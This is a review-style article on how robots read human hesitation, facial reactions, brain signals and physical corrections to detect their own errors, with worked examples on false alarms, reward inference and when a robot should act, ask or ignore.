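In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (September 2026), Xiong, Feng and colleagues present a detector that works on a real assembly task. A robot arm delivered parts to people building a simplified gearbox while a depth camera tracked each person's head, upper body and hands.

The system calculates the hand's speed from its change in position between readings. It counts a moment as hesitation only if three conditions hold:

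- the person and the robot are in a period of collaboration, such as a handover
- the current step is unfinished
- the hand is moving more slowly than a threshold speed.

It then divides the total time that meets these conditions by the total collaboration time. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero at the start.)

If a worker collaborates with the robot for 120 seconds and their hand is almost still for 18 of them while a step is unfinished, the score is 18 ÷ 120 = 0.15. Sitting still for another 40 seconds between handovers doesn't change the score, because the system ignores stillness outside collaboration. This is better than treating every idle moment as doubt.

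The score doesn't reflect how long each pause lasts, so one pause of 18 seconds and eighteen pauses of one second both give 0.15. Xiong and colleagues mention a minimum duration for a pause, but their formula doesn't include one. The score is also a running average, so it falls to 0.075 if the worker collaborates for another two minutes without pausing.

Above all, the score depends on the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. Xiong and colleagues include time the person spends waiting for assistance. If the arm arrives 10 seconds later and the worker waits with still hands, the score rises to 28 ÷ 130, or about 0.22, though the worker is no less sure of what to do. They suggest that a robot could respond to a sustained rise with a slower or smoother handover. But if the worker was waiting for a slow robot, slowing it further would raise the score again.

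### How well does the score hold up?

Ten people, with an average age of about 22, built the gearbox at three levels of difficulty. Their ratings on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, rose from 6.75 at the easiest level to 8.45 at the hardest (p = 0.045). The ratings confirm that the harder levels felt harder, but they don't test the hesitation score.

The main comparison with bodily signals used a composite of five measures. One was hesitation, and the others covered attention to the assembly, the parts and the instructions, and how often attention switched between areas. The composite was significantly associated with heart measurements in seven of the nine people with complete data. Xiong and colleagues report only p-values, not the direction or size of the associations, and one of the nine p-values is negative, which is impossible. The composite and the heart measurements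 may also both drift during a session, which could produce a correlation even if neither tracked workload.

The researchers illustrate hesitation with one representative interaction. During two detected pauses, the person's muscle activity changed, as did their skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become more active. Similar changes also occurred outside the pauses. Skin conductance responds to surprise, fear and effort, so even if the changes had occurred only during pauses, they would not have shown that the person was in doubt. A more direct test would be to show people a recording of their pauses soon afterwards and ask why they stopped.

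Xiong and colleagues call their measures behavioural proxies rather than direct measurements of a mental state. That is a fair description of the composite, but one example is not enough to show that the hesitation score is even a good proxy.

### What could the same 18 seconds mean?

A worker who hesitates may be unsure of the next step, afraid of the robot's arm, politely waiting for it to finish, tired or distracted. Each cause calls for a different response. Instructions would help someone who is unsure but not someone who is afraid, and a robot that takes over from a person who was only being polite will seem rude.

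An extra observation could help to tell apart the two causes in each pair. The tests below follow from what each cause should lead a person to do. Xiong and colleagues did not try them.

| Possible causes | Observation that would help to separate them |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty or fear | Move the arm well away. A frightened person can resume, but an unsure one is still stuck. |
| Uncertainty or waiting | See what happens when the robot finishes. Someone who was waiting starts at once. |
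| Uncertainty or fatigue | Compare steps. Uncertainty should cluster at unfamiliar steps, and fatigue after heavy ones. |
| Uncertainty or distraction | Track gaze. An unsure person looks at the parts or instructions, and a distracted one looks elsewhere. |
| Fear or waiting | Slow the arm without changing whose turn it is. A frightened person may come closer, but a waiting one still waits. |
| Fear or fatigue | Park the arm. Pauses caused by fatigue should continue. |
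| Fear or distraction | Track gaze. A frightened person watches the arm. |
| Waiting or fatigue | Signal that it is the person's turn. A tired person may still need to rest. |
| Waiting or distraction | Check whether the person is following the robot's progress. |
| Fatigue or distraction | Give a short prompt. A distracted person should resume at normal speed, and a tired one more slowly. |

Xiong and colleagues' system already estimates which part of the workspace a person is facing, so it could use some of these clues. Suppose waiting causes three times as many pauses as uncertainty, and people turn to the instructions in 60% of uncertain pauses but only 10% of waiting ones. Before the robot checks where the person is facing, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of waiting. Turning to the instructions is six times as likely when the person is uncertain, so if the person does this, the odds become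 2 to 1 in favour of uncertainty. A robot that then assumed uncertainty would still have a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The camera-based estimate also relies mostly on head direction, so it would miss a glance made with the eyes alone.

Disapproval is hard to distinguish from doubt. A worker may stop because the robot has brought the wrong gear, and the robot could test this by offering a different one. But a worker who was only unsure may accept the second gear because the offer suggests that the first was wrong. A worker may also pause just before physically correcting the robot. Facial reactions might help the robot tell these cases apart, if it can read them reliably.

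Hesitation can also have several causes at once. A tired worker may be more easily distracted, and someone who doesn't know what the robot arm will do next has good reason to be both unsure and afraid.

### Slow choices and weak preferences

Psychologists have a more precise account of delay in one narrow case, when a person chooses between two options. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this account to help a computer learn preferences from both what people choose and how quickly they choose it.

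In this account, the person gathers evidence about two options a little at a time, with random errors. The running total drifts towards the better option, and the person chooses when it reaches a barrier on either side. This happens quickly when one option is much better, but the total wanders back and forth when the two are nearly equal, so a slow choice suggests a near tie.

Two numbers determine the result. The drift, u, is how much more the person values one option than the other. The height of the barrier, a, is how cautious they are, meaning how much evidence they want before they choose. Then

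chance of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2au)),

average decision time = (a ÷ u) × tanh(au).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. At an exact tie, the average time is a², the longest it can be for that person. The formula for the choice is the Boltzmann model for two options, with 2a in the place of β. With time in seconds, the formulas give:

| Strength of preference (u) | Quick chooser (a = 1) | Cautious chooser (a = 2) |
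|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 1.00 s | 50%, 4.00 s |
| 1 | 88%, 0.76 s | 98%, 1.93 s |
| 2 | 98%, 0.48 s | Over 99.9%, 1.00 s |
| 4 | Over 99.9%, 0.25 s | Over 99.9%, 0.50 s |

When the quick chooser's preference doubles from 2 to 4, their choices barely change because they were already picking the better option almost every time, but their average decision time halves. Response time therefore adds the most information when preferences are strong. The researchers give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product, where a faster skip suggests a stronger dislike.

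The computer estimates the strength of a preference by scoring each choice as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, then dividing the average score by the average decision time. For the quick chooser with a preference of 2, this gives 0.96 ÷ 0.48 = 2. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times significantly reduced errors in identifying the option a person liked best. When preferences were weak, response times helped little but did not make the results worse.

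For the cautious chooser with the same preference, the division gives 1 instead of 2, because it measures preference relative to caution. This doesn't matter when a computer ranks options for one person whose caution stays the same, but it does on a factory floor, where a worker may be quick with plastic clips and cautious with a heavy gear. In the table, a cautious person with a clear preference takes as long on average as a quick one with no preference.

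A pause at a workbench also has no clear starting point. In an experiment, timing starts when two options appear on a screen, and the method subtracts a fixed time for perceiving them. Suppose a robot subtracts half a second, but the worker spends two seconds putting down a screwdriver and a quarter of a second choosing. The robot would estimate a decision time of 1.75 seconds. For a quick chooser, that is longer than the average for an exact tie, so the robot would mistake a strong preference for indifference. Similarly, a worker may spend very little of an 18-second pause choosing. A single decision can also be fast or slow by chance, so the method averages over repeated answers.

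Even if a worker hesitates because two options are nearly tied, the hesitation does not show disapproval. The model depends only on the difference in value between the options, and someone may choose slowly between two good grips or two painful ones. Strong disapproval of one option should make the choice faster if the other is acceptable.

The method would fit better where the robot asks a direct question and the person has nothing else to do. In Cella and colleagues' painting study, for example, people compared runs, and a robot could time those comparisons. It would still have to allow for the time people spent trying to remember the earlier run.

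## Can faces and body movements tell a robot it has erred?

A worker who stops because the robot has brought the wrong gear may also frown, laugh or lean in. People often react like this before they speak, and a camera can record these reactions. Many systems describe facial expressions in action units, which are codes for the movements of particular facial muscles, such as those that lower the brow. Free software called OpenFace estimates action units from ordinary video. It is harder to infer from these movements whether the robot has made a mistake.

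### From a face to a reward

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides that step into two stages. In the first, people watch a machine do a task whose reward function the researchers know, and a neural network learns which facial reactions go with which rewards. In the second, someone watches a machine that hasn't been given the rewards, and the machine uses the network to infer them from that person's facial reactions.

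In the first stage, 17 people watched a simple computer game in which a bus drove around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Viewers earned more money if the bus scored more points, so they had a reason to care how it did. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody was deliberately teaching the bus.

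The network received action units and head movements from before and after each event, because people may react early or late. It received no information about the game, so researchers can use it with other tasks, but it can't take into account what the person is reacting to.

Suppose the machine initially assigns equal probability to all three possible rewards for a blue square. The bus hits one, and from the viewer's face the network assigns a probability of 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. After two such reactions, the machine would give +6 a probability of 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 66%. After three, it would be 78%. As with repeated pushes, weak evidence adds up if the reactions are independent.

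The network ranked the three events better than chance on recordings held back from training (p = 0.0024). Cui and colleagues then tried it live with ten new viewers. In nine of the ten sessions, the bus scored better than one moving at random, which is a weak baseline. In seven, it came to favour a ranking of rewards that leads to the best driving.

The researchers also tested the network on people's reactions to a real robot arm sorting cans into a recycling bin. When they pooled the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight recorded motions correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The network's training data included these viewers' reactions to the bus game, so the experiment tested it on a new task but not on new people.

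Six of the researchers tried to rank the bus game's events themselves by watching the viewers' faces. Only one did significantly better than chance, and one did worse than chance on average. The faces therefore contained some information, but most of the researchers could not read it reliably. As in the supervision experiments, the viewers had nothing to do except watch.

### Asking before acting

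A robot can act on a doubtful reading more safely if it checks with the person first. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system for a robot arm that works in this way:

1. Software classifies the person's action units at each moment as a possible reaction to an error or not. If more than half of the last four seconds look like a reaction, it flags a possible error. A language model can also flag one from an ambiguous remark.
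2. The system checks whether the robot was moving at the time or had moved in the previous three seconds. If not, it ignores the flag.
3. The robot pauses.
4. The robot asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?"
5. If the person confirms that something is wrong, the robot apologises and starts a recovery routine. If not, the system temporarily demands a stronger reaction before it asks again.

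People can also report an error aloud at any time.

The movement check keeps the system from counting a smile at a phone message while the robot is idle, but it also makes the system miss almost all errors in which the robot fails to move. One of the test errors was a seven-second pause with a pair of earbuds in the gripper. The system flags an error only if the person's face has shown a reaction for more than two seconds and the robot has moved within the last three. For the system to flag the pause, the person would have to start reacting within about a second of the robot stopping, or still be reacting when it moved again.

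In the evaluation, 14 people used this system and 14 used a version that responded only to spoken reports. They built a bench out of pipes with the robot, then told it which objects to pack into which box. The researchers programmed two errors into each task, such as failing to grip a pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. They had trained the face classifier on a different assembly task, and not on any packing task.

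| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, full system | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected, spoken reports only | 100% | 91.7% |
| Average delay, full system | 9.0 s | 4.8 s |
| Average delay, spoken reports only | 11.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Full system: share of errors detected from reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Full system: delay when detected from reactions | 7.7 s | 5.4 s |
| Full system: delay when the person reported the error | 9.8 s | 4.0 s |

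The 100% detection rate covers only errors that participants later said they had noticed, including those they reported aloud. Facial reactions alone triggered about 23% of the detections in assembly and 46% in packing. The packing result is still encouraging because the classifier had not been trained on that task.

Reading faces also explains only part of the gain in speed. In packing, reactions were no faster than spoken reports from the same group, but people who worked with the questioning robot reported errors sooner, after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.7. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up. They report the same effect in assembly with p = 0.038, but the test statistic they give corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.07. The delay for reactions is also measured only until the system flags a possible error and the robot pauses, so it leaves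 out the time needed to confirm the error with the person.

The researchers don't report how often the robot stopped work needlessly because of a false alarm. They say that participants took the needless questions well, and one thought the robot asked only when it was unsure. Participants rated the full system's handling of errors higher, with a median of 6.25 out of 7 compared with 5. One participant had not planned to report an error because they doubted that the robot could fix it, and another felt uncomfortable telling the robot it was wrong. A question can get an answer from people like these, who would not have pressed a button. But the session took about 50 minutes, and workers might have less patience with such questions over a full shift.

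### A coffee robot in a hallway

Laboratory participants can't easily walk away, chat with friends or look at their phones. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) placed a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. The robot recorded people but did not try to interpret their reactions. In 39 interactions, 49 people experienced 43 errors, such as a missing capsule or cup.

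Two coders noted what people did after errors and during the rest of each interaction. People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. The first reaction came an average of 19 seconds after the error became visible, though the delay varied widely.

| Behaviour | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
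| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns have different denominators. An error is a short event, while an interaction lasted more than five minutes on average. So although the percentages are almost equal, laughter was probably more frequent per minute around errors. But a robot that watches people continuously has to interpret all of their laughter. If this one had treated every laugh as an error, it would have caught 15 errors and raised false alarms in at least 13 interactions.

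Grimaces and shocked expressions were much more specific to errors, but together they accompanied at most 19 of the 43 errors. The coders also knew when the errors occurred, which may have made them more likely to see a grimace at those moments. Physically helping the robot was the clearest sign, but it sometimes caused new errors because the robot could not recognise the help.

Three of the seven people who returned to the robot also reacted visibly when it succeeded at a step it had failed before. One said "oh it worked this time". A movement check would not filter out this reaction, because the robot was moving, but asking the person would show that they were not reacting to an error.

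For 96% of the errors, someone in a group said something informative, compared with 15% when people were alone. But groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, which the robot could misread, compared with one every ten minutes from people alone. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share, and using gaze to work out what people are reacting to.

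### People who notice and show nothing

People may show no visible response to a robot's mistakes in conversation, which can be harder to notice and matter less than a dropped coffee capsule. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people discuss recipes with a talking robot that sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. Most earlier studies lacked this record of what people had noticed.

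The researchers trained several models to recognise these mistakes from video of the person. They measured how often each model would score a random clip with a mistake higher than a random clip without one. The best model reached 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same kind of model reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused, so it could recognise confusion when people showed it.

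Seventeen human raters did no better. They watched 20 clips without sound and classified 56% correctly, but always answering "no mistake" would have been right for 70%. The raters agreed with each other no more often than expected by chance. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it in a way others can see.

The button may have contributed to this, since people who can press a button have less need to frown. The robot never responded to their expressions, and its mistakes had no consequences for them. The lack of sound also matters, because people may express in their voices what they don't show on their faces.

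But adding speech does not solve the problem. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) published facial, head-movement and speech data from 16 hours of conversations with a robot or a voice assistant, along with simple models for other teams to beat. On 20 test sessions, one model detected 40% of the machine's errors and raised 163 false alarms, or about eight per session. Another detected 29% of people's attempts to correct the machine, with 97 false alarms. Two teams later did better than these models.

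### Learning one person's face

People react differently, so a system may do better if it learns from the person it will work with. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used a neckband with two infrared cameras that film the chin and cheeks from below. Software reconstructs the full facial expression from these images, so the wearer doesn't have to face a camera. Participants watched 30 videos, some of which showed people or robots failing, such as a robot falling over during a football match.

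| Accuracy in recognising reactions to failure | Neckband | Ordinary camera with OpenFace |
|---|---|---|
| People not in the training data | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| After training on 5% of the same person's data | 84.7% | 78.8% |

About 58% of the neckband data came from videos without a failure, so the result for new people is only eight percentage points better than always answering "no failure". Even the new people had first spent five minutes copying facial movements to calibrate the neckband.

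The results for familiar people are much better but may be inflated. Parreira and colleagues chose the 5% at random, so the training and test data could contain moments from the same reaction to a video. A stricter test would train the system on some failures and test it on others. The neckband is also sensitive to changes in lighting, and nobody in the study was working with a real robot.

A detector tuned to someone's facial reactions in their first hour with a robot may need to keep learning, or it could miss their milder reactions later on. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) recorded 72 people playing a video game with a robot that sometimes crossed over to help them. Their facial activity was significantly higher during the robot's earlier visits than during later ones, although the robot also helped in a different way in the last two games, which may account for some of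 the drop. In a second dataset, from 40 people whom a robot photographed repeatedly, facial activity also declined slightly.

### Do faces show emotions at all?

Many emotion-recognition systems assume that each emotion has a typical expression, so that a scowl means anger. Candon and colleagues warn that similar expressions can mean different things in different cultures and situations. They cite *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues that challenges attempts to infer emotions from facial movements.

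Two experiments support this objection. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Their faces varied widely for the same emotion, and of 13 emotion categories, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) tested how people in northern Tanzania interpret faces and found little evidence that everyone sees the same emotions in a given face.

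By contrast, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used 45,231 videos of people's reactions from a study across North America, Europe and Japan to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an association across tens of thousands of videos can be real and still be too weak for a robot to infer what one worker feels at one moment. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the question as still open and add that people express emotion with the whole body.

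A robot can avoid much of this dispute because it doesn't have to name an emotion. The system that asks before acting needs only a cue that something has changed. Whether raised eyebrows meant surprise, annoyance or amusement makes no difference, because the person's answer settles what happened. A misreading costs a pause and a question. (The distinction may also matter legally, since the EU restricts systems that infer workers' emotions.)

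This reply works less well for the bus game. Its network didn't name emotions either, but it had to infer whether an event was good or bad and how much it mattered. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration. Mistaking one for another would teach the machine the wrong goal, and the machine wouldn't ask a question that could correct the mistake.

The reply also doesn't help when there is no cue, as in the recipe conversations. A classifier may also miss changes in the faces of people unlike those in its training data, even if it never labels an emotion.

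### Signals from the brain

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, so it doesn't depend on people reacting visibly. When someone notices an error, their own or another's, the recording shows a small dip and rise called an error-related potential. Software can usually detect it within half a second.

*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) used this signal to control a Baxter robot choosing between two objects. A light showed the person which object was right. The robot's arm moved sideways towards its choice, and a switch under the arm marked the instant it started. If the software detected an error signal, the arm changed to the other object. The researchers analysed data from four people who controlled the robot live, with curtains around them to reduce distractions.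 In each session, the software trained on 50 trials before it could influence the robot.

The robot's initial choice was right about 70% of the time. A detector that is equally accurate on right and wrong choices would have to be more than 70% accurate to improve the robot's choices. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles with average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%, so some detectors would fall below that threshold.

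A wrong switch could produce another error signal, because the person saw the robot act against their feedback. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues found that this second signal was often easier to detect. They used it only when analysing recordings afterwards, but a robot could use it to reverse a wrong switch.

All 13 articles in the review describe laboratory experiments. Achanccaray and colleagues report that heavy mental workload and boredom weaken the error signal, and a worker may experience both in one shift. In one system they describe, the robot ended up at the right target 97.3% of the time, even though the system detected error signals with only about 54% accuracy. The supervisor could also correct the robot with hand gestures, which the system read from muscle activity.

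Brain signals could also serve as feedback while a robot learns. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) both used recordings from 12 people to simulate such feedback. The second trained a simulated arm for 250,000 timesteps per policy. Because the feedback was simulated, these experiments leave out some of the main difficulties of using a live person, who may get bored or stop paying attention as the robot improves.

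### When is an EEG worth using?

Even a good average result can hide many cases in which the EEG makes a prediction worse. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measure its value for each prediction separately:

gain = (estimate without EEG − outcome)² − (estimate with EEG − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if there was an error and 0 if there wasn't. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance of an error from its other information, and an 80% chance when it adds the EEG. If there was an error, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome falls from 0.16 to 0.04, a gain of 0.12. If there wasn't, it rises from 0.36 to 0.64, a gain of −0.28.

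The robot has to decide whether to use the EEG before it knows whether the EEG will help. A small neural network therefore estimates how likely the EEG is to help, how large the gain would be if it did, and how large the loss would be if it didn't. It bases these estimates on how confident each prediction is, how much the predictions disagree, and measures taken from the EEG recording. If the EEG has a 60% chance of helping in the example, its expected value is 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.28 = −0.04, so the robot should ignore it even though it would probably help.

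Yu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of recordings. Two dealt with people noticing a robot's errors, and the third with whether the person or the robot would act next. Adding the EEG to every prediction significantly improved the average prediction in the two error datasets but not in the third. It failed to improve 29% to 44% of individual predictions, depending on the dataset. When the researchers used the EEG only for the 40% of predictions where its estimated value was highest, they kept 69% of the average benefit in one error dataset and 87% in the other.

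The largest benefit came in a dataset where the robot's other information was no better than guessing, so almost any useful signal would have helped. In another test, on handovers between a person and a robot, gaze and hand movements were already available. The method used the EEG for only 18 of 880 predictions and accuracy didn't change, but people would still have had to wear the electrodes throughout.

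## Why do these readings go wrong, and when should the robot ask?

A robot can misread a push, a pause or a frown for different reasons, but some causes of error affect all three. More sensors and more data help with some of these causes, but not with the first one below.

### Wants and mistakes can look the same

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup 30 centimetres above the table, and a person pushes it down to 20. The person may judge heights well and want the cup at 20 centimetres. Or they may want it at 30, but from their low chair it looks 10 centimetres higher than it is. The push is the same in both cases, but the robot should keep the cup at 20 centimetres in the first and return it to 30 in the second.

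Watching for longer may not settle the question. If the person moves to a higher chair and stops pushing, the low chair may have misled them before, or they may want cups at different heights depending on where they sit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

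In the coffee example with two hypotheses, someone who disliked a high cup had a 73% chance of pressing it down. Other combinations give the same figure:

| What the person wants | How they choose | Chance of a push |
|---|---|---|
| A low cup and little effort | Usually the better-scoring action | 73% |
| A high cup and a lot of effort | Usually the worse-scoring action | 73% |
| Nothing in particular | Presses high cups down 73% of the time, out of habit | 73% |

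Nobody would believe the explanation in the second or third row, but observing pushes can't rule either one out. Situational confidence also doesn't help, because it drops when no explanation fits, and here all three fit equally well.

Scientists often choose the simplest of such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the second row is about as simple as the first. Explanations like the third row are among the simplest of all. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to describe each human bias and its strength. The researchers argue this last point informally and don't prove it.

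The robot therefore needs something other than behaviour to choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose what they want more often than its opposite, which rules out the second row. To tell apart the two people in the low chair, the robot could assume that wants don't change with the seat, or that people's statements about what they want are usually true. These assumptions are reasonable, and methods that rely on them can work well, but the robot can't learn them from pushes alone. Asking the person doesn't completely avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour.

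### How accurate must the model of a person be?

No model of people is exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in what the robot infers people want. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one.

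The construction places the model's error at the one action the robot observes. Suppose a person can turn a knob anywhere from 0 to 1, and the robot sees them turn it to 1. It infers that they want a high setting. In fact they want a low one, but they greatly overrate a tiny range of settings ending at 1. The range is so narrow that the robot's model of the person is almost perfect on average, yet the only observation falls inside it.

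Real people are unlikely to have biases that line up so neatly with the data, and Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. Under two conditions,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the model of the person.

The error in the model is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person meets. If it is 0.02 and c is 4, the average squared error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to an error of roughly 0.1 in a weight. Halving the error in the model halves the bound on the average squared error.

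One condition is that the data single out one true reward function, which rules out the problem of the low chair by assumption. The other is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the weights, has a single peak and curves downward everywhere by at least c. The researchers give a simple navigation problem that breaks this second condition. Going up is the best move if a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so someone who goes up could have either of two quite different reward functions.

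In tests with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling events, smaller errors in the model of the person went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the model became more like these players, its estimate of where they wanted to land improved. This result is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and the game didn't involve physical corrections to a robot arm. Hong and colleagues warn against relying on the bound where its conditions fail.

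Some errors in the model matter much more than others. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that in a simple setting, a robot that picks the best-fitting weights takes the same actions even if it misjudges how noisy people's choices are, because the mistake only rescales the weights. It is worse to misjudge what kind of errors people make. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that treating every bias as random noise harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and a robot that expects only noise concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

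### Rare errors and frequent alarms

A detector can be right most of the time and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a camera records a worker's face for 100 minutes, divided into 600 ten-second windows, and the robot makes an error in 12 of them. The detector catches 80% of errors (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 90% of the other windows (its specificity). On average, it raises 9.6 true alarms and 58.8 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right.

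| Change to the detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 58.8 | 14% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 12 | 58.8 | 17% |
| Specificity raised to 99% | 9.6 | 5.9 | 62% |
| Used only in the 150 windows when the robot is moving | 9.6 | 13.8 | 41% |

The last row assumes that all 12 errors happen while the robot is moving. Catching every error barely helps, because the false alarms come from the 588 windows without an error. Accuracy is misleading here, because this detector classifies about 90% of windows correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 98%.

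Laboratory tests usually contain far more errors than a working day would. In the recipe conversations that Janssens and colleagues recorded, people marked 27.2% of exchanges as mistakes. With errors that common, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be right. An engineer who relied on that figure would overestimate how often the alarms would be right in a factory.

### The same reading from different people

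A system can also be accurate on average but hardly work for some people. If a detector is right 90% of the time for 95 workers and 50% of the time for the other five, its overall accuracy is still 88%.

There is good evidence that people's bodies and faces differ in ways that affect sensor readings. Muscle sensors need calibrating for each person, and the neckband that read facial reactions worked much better after training on its wearer. Culture affects how people interpret both faces and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Assumptions that seem obvious to a robot's designers may therefore not seem obvious to its users.

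This research has much less evidence about age and disability. Many of the experiments described so far used small groups of students, young adults or people with technical backgrounds, so their results don't show how well a method works for a 60-year-old with arthritis.

The formulas show how a robot can go wrong if it misjudges the effort a push takes. In the coffee example, pushing took one point of effort, but for someone with a painful shoulder it might take three. If that person dislikes a high cup, their chance of pushing at any moment is 27% rather than 73%. After five moments without a push, a robot that still assumes one point would put the chance that they dislike a high cup below 1%, when the correct figure is 21%.

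Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from pushes that waste effort. A tremor wastes effort, so the robot might discount corrections from someone with a tremor even when that person knows exactly what they want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a driverless car has reason to doubt a toddler's decision to switch it off, because a toddler can't reason well about driving. That argument doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, but a robot that estimates people's reliability from how smoothly they move would confuse the adult with the toddler.

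### People change once a robot reads them

Most of the methods so far assume that people behave as they would if the robot learned nothing from them. Milli and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes the person is unaware of the robot. Bobu and colleagues assume that people who correct a robot don't plan around its response.

But people soon learn to adjust their pushes to how the robot responds. Suppose someone notices that the arm moves only half as far as they wanted after each push, so they start pushing twice as hard. In the earlier example, a push that raised closeness to the table by 0.4 raised the weight on closeness by 0.2. If the person now raises closeness by 0.8, the weight rises by 0.4, and the cup may end up scraping the table. Researchers can model the person and the robot as two players who each anticipate the other, but this is much harder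 to compute.

Measurement can also suppress a signal. The button for reporting mistakes may have done this in the recipe conversations, but the experiment can't show whether it did, since everyone had the button.

A robot can produce the behaviour that seems to confirm its reading. If it takes over whenever a worker pauses, the worker may learn to pause and wait for it. The robot then takes over more often, and its records make the worker look like someone who needs a lot of help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar loop in advertising, where a system shows people manipulative adverts and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

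### When to act, ask or ignore

Since some readings will always be wrong, the robot needs a rule for when to act on them and when to ask. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked one out for LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to schedule a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this and, based on that estimate, opened the calendar, asked first or did nothing.

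The same reasoning works for a robot. Let p be the probability that its reading is right, b the gain from acting on a correct reading, h the harm from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of asking. Doing nothing counts as zero. If the person always answers correctly, the average results are:

- act: p × b − (1 − p) × h
- ask, then act only if the person confirms: p × b − c
- ignore: 0.

Acting and asking both bring the gain when the reading is right, so acting is better than asking when the expected harm from a wrong reading, (1 − p) × h, is less than the burden of asking, c. Here p is the probability that the reading is right. Ignoring the reading is better than asking when the expected gain, p × b, is less than c.

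With b = 10, h = 20 and c = 2, the robot should act on the reading if p is above 0.9, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.9, and ignore the reading if p is below 0.2.

| Probability that the reading is right | Act | Ask | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | −15.8 | −0.6 | 0 | Ignore |
| 50% | −5 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |

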